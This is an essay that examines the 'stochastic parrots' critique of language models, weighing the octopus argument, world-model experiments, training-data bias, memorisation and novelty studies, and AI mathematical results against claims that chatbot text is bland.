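The first claim was almost literally true of an older technology. An n-gram model counts which words followed each short run of words in its training text, usually a run of five or fewer. Unless its developers adjust the counts, it can only produce runs that appear in that text. A chatbot's probabilities can depend on thousands of words of context, and almost no passage of that length has occurred before, so the network has to generalise from different passages instead of counting. It also gives every token some probability, so it can write sequences that are not in its training text, and researchers can measure how often it does.

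Although a language model emits one token at a time, it can fit its words to an ending several words ahead, which is not what "haphazardly" suggests. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" before it produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

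### The octopus

The claim about meaning rests on an argument from the year before. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where the letters stand for natural language understanding, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression in a language with an intent that a person can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. Intents usually concern things outside language, since somebody who says "open the window" wants a window opened. A language model's training data contain the expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can reveal which intent belongs to which expression, so a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

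To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands but is very good at spotting patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, O gets by with praise, because B used to praise such messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to fight it off with some sticks. O doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and has nothing useful to suggest.

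Bender later proposed a version without the octopus. In it, someone who knows no Thai sits in a National Library of Thailand that has no pictures and no words in other languages. Bender argues that the visitor could spend years there and learn which words go together, but would never learn what they mean. In slides for a talk on uses of language models in medicine, Bender stresses that babies, by contrast, learn language through interaction, and that exposure through television or radio alone is not enough.

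The octopus story is an argument, but it also predicts that an emergency will expose O. That prediction was wrong about language models. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that they considered this sum beyond "any pure LM" and says the goalposts have since moved. GPT-3, a pure language model that OpenAI released in the same year as Bender and Koller's paper, could do such sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it also got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, and that a search of the training text found fewer than 1 per cent of the test sums.

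The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a later lecture in which Bender said that a model's output, when correct, is correct "just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of twenty stock answers. As a statistical claim, this can't be right, since GPT-3's sums were far more accurate than blind guesses. Bender put the point more defensibly in *Unsafe AI for Education*, where she said that a model is always working out a likely next word, whether or not the result is true. That describes a base model well, because its training rewards predicting whatever text comes next, whether it is a fact or a popular falsehood, but it fits less well when developers have also rewarded the model for correct answers and for code that runs.

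Defenders of the argument have a good reason not to be impressed by test scores. Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which a model had to pick the missing step of an argument from two options. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77 per cent, close to the score of untrained people. But the word "not" often indicated the right answer, and once the researchers made such clues equally common in right and wrong options, BERT did no better than chance. The 2021 paper drew on this kind of result when it denied that language models understand anything.

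Harder tests have not ended the disagreement. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) uses a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence." Someone translating it into French has to know whether "they" means the police or the protestors, and the answer changes if "feared" is replaced with "advocated." Bender writes that surface patterns can approximate the answer, but that the general case requires understanding. Language models now do well on collections of such sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded in a 2022 review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, that the test had been a poorer measure of common sense than its inventors hoped.

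Bender's encyclopedia article also explains why fluent answers persuade people. Readers make sense of a text by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, so they imagine a mind behind it. People did this even in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules, mostly to turn users' statements into questions. Bender says today's chatbots are more complex but still "only manipulating linguistic form".

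This answer protects the argument but limits what it can explain. If O's failure to help with the bear is evidence that O doesn't understand, then success would have to be some evidence that it does. If no behaviour could be evidence either way, then the claim that a model writes "without reference to meaning" doesn't predict anything about what it will write, so it can't explain why the writing is bland.

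### Meaning from relations between words

Bender and Koller's definition places meaning partly outside language, and some critics reject it for that reason. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning is the role it plays among other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists. They know what it would do and which laws of physics forbid it, and most of them learned this from words. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, rather than looking at its training data.

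Colour is a hard case for this view, because understanding colour words seems to require sight. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how models trained only on text represented colour words with how the colours are arranged in a space based on human perception. The two arrangements partly matched, so text apparently carries some information about which colours resemble each other.

Relations alone can't determine everything about what a text describes. If a description of a town uses only "left of" and "right of", you can swap the two phrases throughout and the statements will still be consistent with one another, but they will describe the town's mirror image. Someone who has only the text can't tell which of the two towns is real. The octopus argument is right about this. But the text is missing only one bit, in the sense used in the last section, and a look at one street corner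 would supply it.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few such clues are enough. They gave GPT-3 simple text grids with examples of which words went with which positions or directions, then asked it about words that had no example. The largest model often answered correctly. It also handled a rotation of the whole scheme, but did much worse when the researchers assigned the words at random, which destroys the relations between them. The model seems to have already learned how the words relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

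Bender grants part of this. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she distinguishes a word's conventional meaning, which a community of speakers shares, from what a speaker is trying to convey with it. A language model has access to "a shadow of the first one", she says, because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Piantadosi and Hill could accept the metaphor, since a shadow preserves an outline, and they think the outline is much of meaning. The remaining dispute is largely about the speaker's intent.

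### World models

The best way to predict text might be to reconstruct the situation it describes, even if text lacks a direct link to the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The researchers trained a small network to continue lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. After training on random legal games, it produced an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

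A network could conceivably do that from statistics about moves alone. To check, the researchers trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity, and it was nearly always right. A probe can pick up information that the main network never uses, so they also changed the internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The main network's predicted moves were then legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed, because it tracked "my disc" and "your disc" rather than black and white.

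Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on Java code, without any inputs or outputs, could not learn to run it. In a similar experiment, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. They could read the robot's intermediate positions from the model's internal states, although the training text did not contain those positions. But the text did contain each program's starting and final grids, which Bender and Koller's example excludes, so the experiment doesn't directly refute them.

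Such models of the world can also be poor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed about 1 per cent of the real streets, which a driver with an accurate map could have avoided, the network's accuracy fell to roughly two-thirds.

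The paper's flat denial of "any model of the world" is therefore too strong as a claim about what prediction can produce. It is less clear how far the Othello result applies to chatbots, because Othello moves determine the board exactly, while ordinary writing constrains the facts only loosely, and some writers are mistaken or lying. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who reread the paper's definition line by line, accepts that a model's text may rest on a model of "its own world", by which he means a closed system that reflects how people speak, including their biases, and not the present state of things. He thinks a chatbot that looks up a train timetable is more useful but still receives only more text about the train. Someone reading a timetable at home also receives only text, but has presumably seen a train before.

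### Images, feedback and the reader

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from other data, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. Many chatbots now train on images as well as text, so the argument as first stated no longer covers them. Bender answers in *Unsafe AI for Education* that people will overestimate whatever link between text and image a model has, because they do so much of the sense-making themselves. That is a warning about how we judge such systems, but it doesn't show that the link is missing.

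Post-training also complicates the paper's claim that a model's text isn't based on any model of the reader. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts people's preferences. This is a model of readers in a fairly ordinary sense, even if it represents a typical rater rather than the person typing. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, finds this claim the hardest of its denials to accept. He writes that a whole industry calibrates the text to an imagined reader.

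The paper supports its denials by stating that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The obvious objection is that much of the Web is people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio replies that the text keeps the surface of those exchanges but not the intent behind them, and he compares the model to a dog that can go to church but cannot be Catholic.

Whether a chatbot has communicative intent depends on how intent is defined. If choosing words for their expected effect on a reader is enough, post-training gives a chatbot something like intent. If intent requires somebody who wants to be understood, most people would say a chatbot has none. The 2021 paper suggests a more practical test in a footnote: whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Under that test, a court ruling could change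 the answer without any change to the model or its prose.

### Whose views a model reproduces

Under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", Bender and colleagues argue that a collection of text as large as the Web does not necessarily represent everyone, because it becomes narrower at each stage, beginning with who writes. The training text for GPT-2 came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls.

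Harassment drives some people off the large platforms. The paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended the accounts of people who had received death threats but not those of the senders. People who go elsewhere may be missing from the training data, because programs that gather text by following links are less likely to find a site with few links to it. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

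Developers then filter what they have gathered. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to select Web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Nobody measured what else the program removed. Another well-known collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concerned sex, and some, such as "twink", are common on sites by and for gay people. A filter meant to remove pornography and abuse could therefore also remove pages where members of a minority describe themselves.

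These modest losses multiply. Suppose a group writes 10 per cent of all pages, and the program that gathers pages picks up the group's half as often as other people's. The group's share falls to 5.3 per cent. If a filter then keeps its pages half as often as the rest, the share falls to 2.7 per cent. Top-p sampling could remove the group's views from the output entirely if the tokens that would begin them are not among the likely ones it keeps.

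The paper's other term for lost variety is "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk, but a model trained on older text reproduces the older framing. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings sooner and more fully, and went back to earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned the previous coverage. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now replace their chatbots frequently, which reduces the problem, although most of the text that any new model learns from is still old. Bender and colleagues also foresaw a loop in which biased output ends up on the Web and in the training data of later models.

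These claims concern whose views a model reproduces, and they don't imply that its prose is dull. Much of the paper's concern is with slurs, abuse and extremist propaganda, which are not bland. One of its examples is a study in which GPT-3 wrote as a conspiracy theorist. A model could write vividly or blandly whether it drew its opinions only from young American men or from a representative range of people.

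Post-training complicates the paper's account of where models' views come from. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked several models questions from American opinion polls. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models also trained on human feedback leaned towards the answers of liberal, well-educated and wealthier respondents. One of these models gave a probability of over 99 per cent to approving of Joe Biden, though Americans were divided on him. The Web's imbalances alone would not produce that shift, since the base models were trained on Web text too.

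A language model's lack of intent doesn't imply that its text is bland. Someone might argue that a text with nobody behind it has no point of view and is therefore bland. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" and that readers supply a speaker even when there is none. If so, they should also be able to supply a personality, and a text produced without intent could strike them as opinionated or funny. Intent doesn't prevent blandness either, since people who mean to communicate can still write bland memos.

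### How the phrase outgrew the paper

The paper drew press coverage before it was published. Google asked Gebru, who helped lead its team on AI ethics, to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company told her it had accepted her resignation. She and many colleagues regarded this as a firing. Google later dismissed Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The earliest articles in Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, date from that December, three months before the conference.

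At that time few people outside the field had reason to use the phrase. Quanta Magazine (2025), in an oral history of language research, notes that its 2019 report on BERT never used the term "large language model". The release of ChatGPT changed that, and soon afterwards, in December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society later chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes a newspaper column from that January, according to which the phrase had slipped out of Bender's control and people often credited it to male researchers.

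Altman's retort has some force against a narrow reading of the phrase, since people also reuse phrases they have heard and often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. Bender sees the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claim to be building artificial intelligence. According to WHYY, she also replies that people reuse words because the words mean something to them and they want to convey something. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from shared habits that people and models are the same. It doesn't independently show what models lack, because it relies on the same notion of intent as the original argument.

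In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender also revises the metaphor, saying it is better drawn from the verb "to parrot" than from the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. Asked whether a model that produces new text can be parroting, she answers that "stochastic" accounts for the new text, because the system repeats things back at random, according to a probability distribution, and so not word for word. This is a much weaker claim than the popular one that chatbots copy. Bender objects to using the phrase as an insult. She considers it a plain description of a language model, but dehumanising when applied to a person.

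The authors have since focused mostly on harm. In March 2023 the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, held an event about the paper. The announcement, *Stochastic Parrots Day*, mentioned exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who had claimed that chatbots were sentient. In November 2026, Gebru was still criticising the environmental harm of data centres, in a podcast that Duran (2026) introduces in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Others defend the metaphor itself, and *In defense of stochastic parrots* argues that language models are stochastic parrots.

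Salvaggio admits he is increasingly confused about what the paper claims and what people say it claims. His own version of a stochastic parrot is a system that writes fluently but without informed intention or accountability. He suspects that this differs from the original. His version does omit the claims that experiments have weakened, such as that language models stitch text together haphazardly and have no model of the world, and it doesn't address style.

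Bender comes closest to explaining sameness in the WHYY interview, where she calls systems that output the likely next word a "homogenizing force". She expects people who use them as writing aids to produce very similar texts, and she hopes that some writers will respond with new slang and metaphors to set themselves apart. Her prediction is reasonable, but the mechanism is incomplete. A program that always took the most likely word would write the same text every time, but chatbots sample from a model's probabilities, and sampling by itself preserves the variety in them, as it did with the film's reviews.

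## How much model text is copied, and how much is new

The "stochastic parrot" definition includes the claim that a language model stitches together sequences from its training data. Several research groups have tested this by searching the training data for sequences from model output. The results depend heavily on how long a sequence must be to count as copied, and they mean little without a comparison with people, who also reuse phrases they have read.

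### Kinds of reuse

Suppose a model's training data contain the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower." The model could use it in at least four ways.

| Kind of reuse | Example | What a search for the words would find |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | The same sentence | The whole sentence |
| Paraphrase | "Thin air lets a kettle boil before it reaches 100 degrees." | Little or nothing |
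| Recombination | A sea shanty about making tea on Mont Blanc | Stock phrases from shanties and from physics |
| New idea | "So a thermometer in a kettle can tell you how high you have climbed." | Little or nothing |

The idea about the thermometer is centuries old, but whoever had it first needed no new words for it. It also combines facts that were already known, so an idea can be both new and a recombination. A search for matching words can't distinguish the new idea from the paraphrase, because neither matches the wording of the original.

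Short sequences are nearly always old, even in a sentence that nobody has written before. Here is an invented one:

"She kept the rest of the afternoon in a drawer under the stairs."

The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-word sequences that do not occur in the training text. For example, a 13-word sentence that starts with "She kept the", contains "afternoon in a drawer" and ends with "under the stairs" has 11 three-word sequences. If all of them are ordinary English, its novelty at that length is zero. Of its ten four-word sequences, only "afternoon in a drawer" is likely to be new, so its novelty is 10 per cent. Two of its nine five-word sequences contain that phrase, so if the other seven are old, its novelty is 22 per cent. The whole sentence is a single 13-word sequence, so its novelty at that length is 100 per cent.

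All these figures describe the same sentence, so a report that model text is "90 per cent original" is meaningless unless it gives the length of the word sequences being compared. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of four to six words, because shorter sequences are almost never new and longer ones almost always are.

### Early searches

Results from before 2025 are of historical interest, since companies have replaced the models several times. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) developed a set of tests called RAVEN and applied it to GPT-2 and some smaller models. The models' text was less novel than human text of the same kind in its short sequences of words, but at least as novel in the overall structure of its sentences. GPT-2 also occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

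Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) built a tool called Rusty-DAWG to search the Pythia models' training data for word sequences of any length. Sequences longer than four words were less often new in the models' text than in human text, while shorter ones were more often new. Larger models copied more, and so did models whose sampling settings favoured likely tokens.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, asked how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets of the Web. For a minimum length L, they find the share of words in a text x that belong to no sequence of L or more words in a reference collection of 900 million Web documents. They call this share uniq(x, L), and add it up over a range of lengths:

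Creativity Index = Σ uniq(x, n), for n ≥ L

People scored 66.2 per cent higher on average than the models, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2. The gap was 31.1 per cent for poems, 52.2 per cent for novels and 115.3 per cent for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5 per cent, so some of the models' new wording expressed familiar content. Lu and colleagues compare language models to DJs, who remix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers.

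Their human baseline is demanding because it consists of published novels, popular poems and famous speeches. Even among professionals the index varies a lot, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 per cent higher than *Twilight*. The index also rises little when a writer joins old phrases in a new way. For example, the invented sentence "She kept the rest of the afternoon in a drawer under the stairs" has zero uniqueness at a length of five words if "She kept the rest of the afternoon in a" and "in a drawer under the stairs" can both be pieced together from five-word sequences on the Web. Every word then belongs to an old sequence, even though joining the two parts creates the only odd thing about the sentence, an afternoon that somebody can put away.

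Lu and colleagues had no suitable Web collection for GPT-4, which was trained on newer text, so they compared its output with text from three other models. People's writing scored 30.3 per cent higher than GPT-4's, which shows that GPT-4's output resembles other models' text more than people's writing does. The comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-4 copied from the Web.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, looked at how models respond to ordinary requests, such as for a travel blog post or a tutorial. They checked the responses against ten terabytes of Web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, about the length of "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". These matches made up roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the models' text. The share was at least three times as high in explanatory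 writing as in creative writing, and it reached 27 per cent in encyclopedia articles.

The median overlap with the Web was zero for human-written stories, explanations and film reviews, the three kinds of text with a human comparison. But overlap in the human reviews averaged more than 7 per cent, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews that matched Web text almost entirely, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

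The overlap came partly from memorisation and partly from common phrasing. When models wrote news articles about real events, they reproduced almost twice as much text for events from before their training data ended as for later ones. Articles about the later events still contained matches, which must have come from general habits of news writing or from older stories. Only about 2.5 per cent of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000.

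### Less copying, more recognisable

In the early studies, models reused more wording than people did, but the studies don't establish which stage of training is responsible. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1 per cent, meaning that chatbots overlapped with the Web more than base models did. Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite with OLMo-7B, a small model with public training data. In lines of poetry, 41 per cent of the base model's five-word sequences were new, compared with 71 per cent for the chatbot version and 36 per cent for human writers.

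Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of Web text instead of each model's own training data. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation less likely. Anand, Singh and colleagues searched a general collection that overlaps with the one Lu and colleagues used, and also found that chatbots reused less wording than base models. They had pairs of models continue the same human-written openings and kept the continuations to similar lengths. For every word in a continuation, they measured the longest sequence starting there that also occurred in the collection, and averaged the lengths.

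| Kind of text | Average match, base models (words) | Average match, chatbots (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| Stories | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| College essays | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Opinion pieces | 5.11 | 4.78 |

The human continuations matched the most, with 11.74 words for news. The collection included some of the sources the human texts came from, so the search could find the texts themselves. The result is therefore not evidence that people copy more than models.

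The models in this study are newer than those Lu and colleagues tested, and developers have since changed how they do post-training, which may explain the disagreement. Recent small and medium-sized models seem to copy less after post-training. Yet Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5 per cent of the continuations by these post-trained chatbots and only 9.2 per cent of those by base models. If the recognisable style of chatbots came from piecing together Web text, Pangram should have flagged the base models more often, because they reuse more of the Web's wording.

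### New wording without new ideas

A model can raise its n-gram novelty simply by writing nonsense. To allow for this, Padmakumar and colleagues define novelty as the harmonic mean of originality o, the share of new sequences, and quality q, as rated by another language model:

2oq / (o + q)

Taking the harmonic mean of originality and quality keeps odd wording from making up for poor quality. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has a harmonic mean of only 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. On this measure, the chatbot version of OLMo-7B scored higher than the human reference lines in poetry but well below people on practical puzzles, such as getting something done with a few household objects. Its solutions to the puzzles used nearly as much new wording as the human ones but scored 0.62 for quality, against 0.91. When the researchers raised the temperature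 of the base model, originality kept rising, but beyond some point quality fell faster.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a more direct test, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge phrases from New Yorker stories and from passages by language models. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense on its own, suited its context and struck the writer as novel. When a phrase was among the quarter with the newest wording, the writers judged it not creative about 91 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the creative phrases had less novel wording than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but the writers did not think it worked in its context.

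In text from the OLMo models, phrases with more novel wording were less likely to suit their context. Human writing showed no such effect. A phrase by GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 had about half the odds of being creative that a human phrase had. That comparison used only five passages from each model, and the human writing was New Yorker fiction, which is a high standard.

A wide vocabulary doesn't guarantee variety either. *SlopBench* (2026) measured how long a text can run before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and every model scored higher than the matching human texts in every type of writing. In emails, where model and human texts were closest in length, the models scored between 107 and 150 and people scored 101.5. But Mistral Large, whose vocabulary was about average among the models, was one of those that kept opening their texts in the same way.

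An essay can also make familiar claims in new wording. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) compared 1,375 essays by people with 1,000 by AI and measured how unusual their claims were. The AI essays scored 0.037 and the human ones 0.170, although their arguments were about equally complex in structure. A claim may be rare because it is wrong, and across the essays, unusual claims tended to go with lower quality. Still, a search for copied phrases would miss this difference, which seems closer than copying to what readers complain about.

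### Memorised books and articles

Language models store some text word for word. The usual evidence is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Even a model that gave each token in such a passage a probability of 90 per cent would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). A model that regularly reproduces such a passage has almost certainly stored it.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised even parts of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely, and the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book. The model had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

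As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested the model on a novel published after its training. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of producing any passage in the new novel. Coincidence therefore doesn't plausibly explain the Harry Potter result.

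Such cases don't show up in an average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from a large collection of books. An AI company can correctly cite this figure to argue that memorisation is rare, even though a novelist can also correctly cite *1984* to argue that a model contains whole books.

Commercial chatbots have memorised text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found memorised books in four of them, but it tested only 14 titles and so gives no general rate. Researchers have also recovered passages of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. Chatbots can even copy text in answer to ordinary requests. Aerni and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus had reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes this way.

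Another recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, put memorisation far higher, at up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the figure is invalid. It includes any five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", and pools matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. The models had also received detailed summaries of the passages they were supposed to reproduce, so some of the words could have come from the summaries.

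In 24 of the paper's 243 results, between 20 and 51 per cent of a book counted as memorised even though no single answer matched its own passage for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that other results in the paper, with matches of hundreds of words, are real memorisation. The dispute matters because people are planning to use the paper in court. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) formally defines when a match is valid evidence, to prevent such disputes. A five-word match is much too short to be evidence, for the same reason that nearly all of the sentence about the afternoon is old.

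These findings contradict Chiang's claim that an exact sequence of words from the Web will never turn up in the compressed copy. He reasoned that the copy is too small to hold the original. It is too small to hold the whole Web, but it could still hold some passages exactly. Some passages appear on the Web thousands of times, and memorising them improves compression. At about one bit per character, a 200-character passage takes about 200 bits to encode, or 200,000 bits if it appears on 1,000 pages. A model that has memorised the passage saves nearly all of those bits. A good compressor should therefore store the most repeated text exactly and the rest approximately.

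This fits what Cooper and colleagues found, since people quote Harry Potter all over the Web. They suspected that popular books would be memorised more, but they write that it is not fully understood why a model memorises one text and not another.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for bland writing. Long copied passages are rare in ordinary answers, and the books that models have memorised most fully are not known for being dull.

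### Recombination and discovery

Recombining old parts can produce something new. A mathematical proof is a recombination in the strictest sense, because each step applies an accepted rule to statements that are already available. The hard part is choosing among the combinations. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Finding the rare sequence that solves an open problem is therefore a discovery, even if every token in it is old.

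In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. The answer is three for three points, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and five for four points, placed at the corners of two such triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points the answer grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounts. OpenAI published comments by leading mathematicians alongside the result, and Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, notes that readers can follow how the model reached it in its written reasoning. The model can't have copied the disproof, since nobody had found one before. A blurred average of mathematicians' writing on the problem would presumably have supported the conjecture.

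In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives is NP-hard, so probably no fast program can do it in every case. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. When he wrote, the day after the release, people appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs, so it was too early to say whether this one introduces new ideas or cleverly combines known techniques.

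According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result on the same problem when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

By November, Aaronson was using the term "stochastic parrot" to mock the critics. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checked proof, Aaronson titled his announcement *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for belittling the models.

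So recombination does not rule out discovery, at least in a field where a program can check a finished proof step by step.

### Why new mathematics does not settle the question of prose

A mathematical discovery needs only one success. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise repeats the same familiar mistake. If its developers run 5,000 attempts and use a proof checker to throw out the failures, they have a 99 per cent chance of getting a proof. Nearly all the model's attempts are alike, but the public sees only the successful one. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for a story usually reads the first one it writes, which will almost always be typical.

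Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used for the Unique Games proof, can verify a proof, but no program can check a story that way. Developers can have people or other models rate stories, but the ratings reflect taste, and many raters may like a story that resembles the others. Training on mathematics with checkable answers may therefore make a model better at finding proofs without making its stories more varied.

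Variety also matters more in stories than in proofs, since a thousand copies of the same proof do no harm. When people say that chatbots all sound the same, they are complaining about getting the same story over and over.

A solution to a hard problem can still be badly written. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear and complained that it kept dropping the names of earlier works.

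## What people mean when they call chatbot text bland

Readers of chatbots' stories, essays and emails usually complain that the text is too ordinary, whereas Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof too strange. But "bland" can refer to at least four complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four complaints

Suppose a town council closes a swimming pool, and someone asks a chatbot for a short comment. It might write: "Swimming pools play a vital role in our communities. While some residents are disappointed, others recognise the need for difficult decisions."

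The comment's wording is predictable, its content could apply to any pool in any town, and it takes no side. Nobody means it, since no disappointed or resigned resident wrote it. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

| Complaint | A comment with only this fault |
|---|---|
| Predictable wording | "At the end of the day, the council dropped the ball. It shut the Mill Lane pool with 212 children halfway through their lessons, and it should open it again." |
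| Generic content | "A council that drains a swimming pool is a burglar who steals the bath." |
| No point of view | "Since August, the Mill Lane pool has held eleven inches of rain, a shopping trolley and a heron." |
| Nobody who means it | "I learned to swim at Mill Lane, badly, holding on to my brother's ear, and I want it back." |

Suppose a chatbot wrote the comment about the brother's ear and residents wrote the others. You can detect the predictable wording with a language model, which gives "ball" a high probability after "dropped the". To check for generic content, you can change the name of the town and see whether anything becomes false. To check for a point of view, you can ask a reader what the writer wants the council to do. The comment about the heron is vivid, but a reader couldn't tell from it what the writer wants.

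The brother's complaint that nobody meant the words can't be checked this way. The first three complaints are about the text, but his is about where it came from. If a resident had written exactly the same words, somebody would have meant them, so a reader who doesn't know the source can't judge his complaint.

### Chiang on drafts and choices

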